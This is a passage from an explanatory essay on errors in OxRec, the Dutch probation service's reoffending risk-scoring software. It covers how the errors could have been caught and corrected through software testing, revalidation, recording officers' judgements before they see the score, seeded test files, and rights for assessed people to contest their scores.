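OxRec's faults were of several kinds, and most were invisible to an officer with one file in front of her.

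| Fault | Could an officer notice it in one case? | What could have revealed or corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped formulas and wrong drug weight | Hardly, since the scores looked plausible | Checking the software against the published formula |
| Severe mental illness left out | Yes, if training had explained it | A warning on the screen, and new weights |
| Old Swedish data and changed definitions | No | Comparing predictions with later reoffending in the Netherlands |
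| Neighbourhood and income as possible stand-ins for ethnicity | No, since she couldn't see their weight | Testing the formula without them |
| Score shown just before the final judgement | Only with difficulty, since people rarely notice their own anchoring | Recording a judgement first |

Checking the software has the most direct evidence behind it, because that is how the inspectors found the errors. The formula was public, so a tester could have scored a few dozen invented cases by hand and compared the results with the software's. Almost any case would have exposed the swap. Inspectors who checked the service's software for Static-99R and two related tools found no calculation mistakes, perhaps because adding whole points leaves less to get wrong. An agency also has to repeat the tests after every change, because repairing one error can expose another, as the case of the short-term prisoners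 who had the right formula by accident shows.

### Checking predictions against what happened

The Dutch validation study did not reveal the software errors because it predated the service's use of OxRec. A later study would need to use the scores that officers saw.

Such a study could probably have found the problem by 2021. The service scores tens of thousands of people a year, and the two-year results for the first of them were due in 2020. Suppose the software gives 1,000 people leaving prison an average risk of 40%, when the true figure is 45%. About 450 will reoffend instead of 400, a gap of 50, while chance alone would usually produce a gap of no more than about 30. The comparison would have given someone a reason to investigate, though it would not have shown whether the cause was the code, the old data or the effect of supervision.

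Revalidation can also settle arguments about individual factors. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The probation service replied that the score changed the results by only 0 to 2% on average. If so, removing it would reduce accuracy only slightly. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid considers the score's use hard to justify. But the service never tested the formula without neighbourhood or income. According to Coenradie and Van Bruggen, the review now under way will remove these factors only if they lead to unjustified distinctions between people.

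### Judging before seeing the score

The OxRec software could have asked for the officer's judgement before it showed the score, and then let her revise it. The two experiments on legal cases described earlier support this order, because seeing a wrong answer first made people less accurate. The change would add little work for Dutch officers, who already complete the guide to nine areas of life before they reach OxRec.

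People may put less effort into a first answer if they know they can change it, as some participants in the RisCanvi experiment seem to have done. So an agency should also check how well the first judgements predict reoffending, because the extra step is only a formality if they are no better than guesses.

Recording both judgements would also solve much of the government's problem with tracing harm. If an officer entered "high", saw a score in the medium range and changed her answer to "medium", the record would show that the score had probably influenced her. If the service later discovered an error, it could find her case and review the advice.

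While OxRec is paused, the service could easily learn more by running the old software in the background, hiding the result from officers, and checking whether their judgements still match it in about 78% of cases. A much lower rate would suggest that seeing the score had changed many of their judgements.

A log of overrides and reasons is less useful on its own. Having to give written reasons did not stop US federal officers from making poor overrides. The Dutch rule required reasons only from officers who disagreed with the score, which made agreement the easier choice. Also asking for reasons for a random sample of agreements would correct this imbalance. The log should also record the software version, so that the agency can find every case an error affected.

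### Test cases and time

Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. This helps because people become careless about things they rarely find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported an experiment in which people missed 30% of targets when 1% of the images contained one, but 7% when half did.

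A probation service could do something similar with training files. One file might contain a score based on someone else's convictions, and another a score that doesn't account for a man's psychosis. The files would have to include correct scores too, since otherwise an officer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. There seems to be little direct evidence on this method in criminal justice. Officers may also recognise the test files, and a false file must never reach a court. Even so, it is one of the few ways to measure whether reviewers can do what the agency claims they do.

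Reviewers need time as well as skill. An extra 15 minutes for each of the 43,500 assessments a year would add up to about 10,900 hours, or roughly seven full-time posts. A national service could afford that, but an agency that has automated its scoring to save staff hours may be less willing to spend them on review. No study described here establishes how long a proper review takes, so an agency would have to compare results under different workloads. It could start by measuring how long officers take between seeing the score and entering their judgement. If they usually take a few seconds, they are probably not reviewing the score.

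### Who can stop the tool?

The inspectors warned the three probation organisations about OxRec in July 2025, but the organisations kept using it until 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. Van Bruggen told parliament that pausing responsibly had not seemed possible earlier, because so many officers needed new working arrangements. At the usual rate, the organisations would have used OxRec about 25,000 times in those seven months, including some after the service had corrected the swap.

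During the pause, officers rely on structured professional judgement, and a colleague checks their advice. The colleague can catch an oversight, but reading the first officer's conclusion before forming a view can anchor the colleague's judgement, as a score can. The service still uses Static-99R and the two related tools for men suspected or convicted of sex offences. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security expects OxRec to return after repairs because it values the tool's efficiency and consistency. The ministry promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026, but none appears to be public yet.

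Someone senior needs the power to withdraw the tool for everyone, because an individual officer can only depart from particular scores. That person also needs a fallback procedure that staff have already practised. The Dutch service had most of a fallback in its structured guide. If it had written the new working arrangements in 2018, it could presumably have paused OxRec within days of the warning.

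### What can the person being assessed do?

According to the Algorithm Register, the assessed person gets a copy of the advice, with OxRec's results in an appendix. Since the weights are public, he is better placed to check his result than a defendant with a COMPAS score. A lawyer who had the 13 answers could have recalculated the result at any time since 2018 and found that it was wrong. Either nobody did this, or the probation service did not act on it.

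Few defendants have a lawyer who can work through a Cox regression. A usable right to contest a score would give the defendant the answers used to calculate it, a plain explanation of what raised or lowered it, and someone obliged to recalculate it on request. This would work best for correcting factual errors, because defendants can easily tell that they have no conviction for assault, but not that their drug use should have added 0.571 to the score.

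Complaints would also miss errors that understate the risk, which made up three quarters of the mistakes about general reoffending in the inspectors' simulation. A defendant has no reason to complain about a score that is too low, and a future victim will never see it. But the prosecutor gets the same report and could ask for the recalculation instead.
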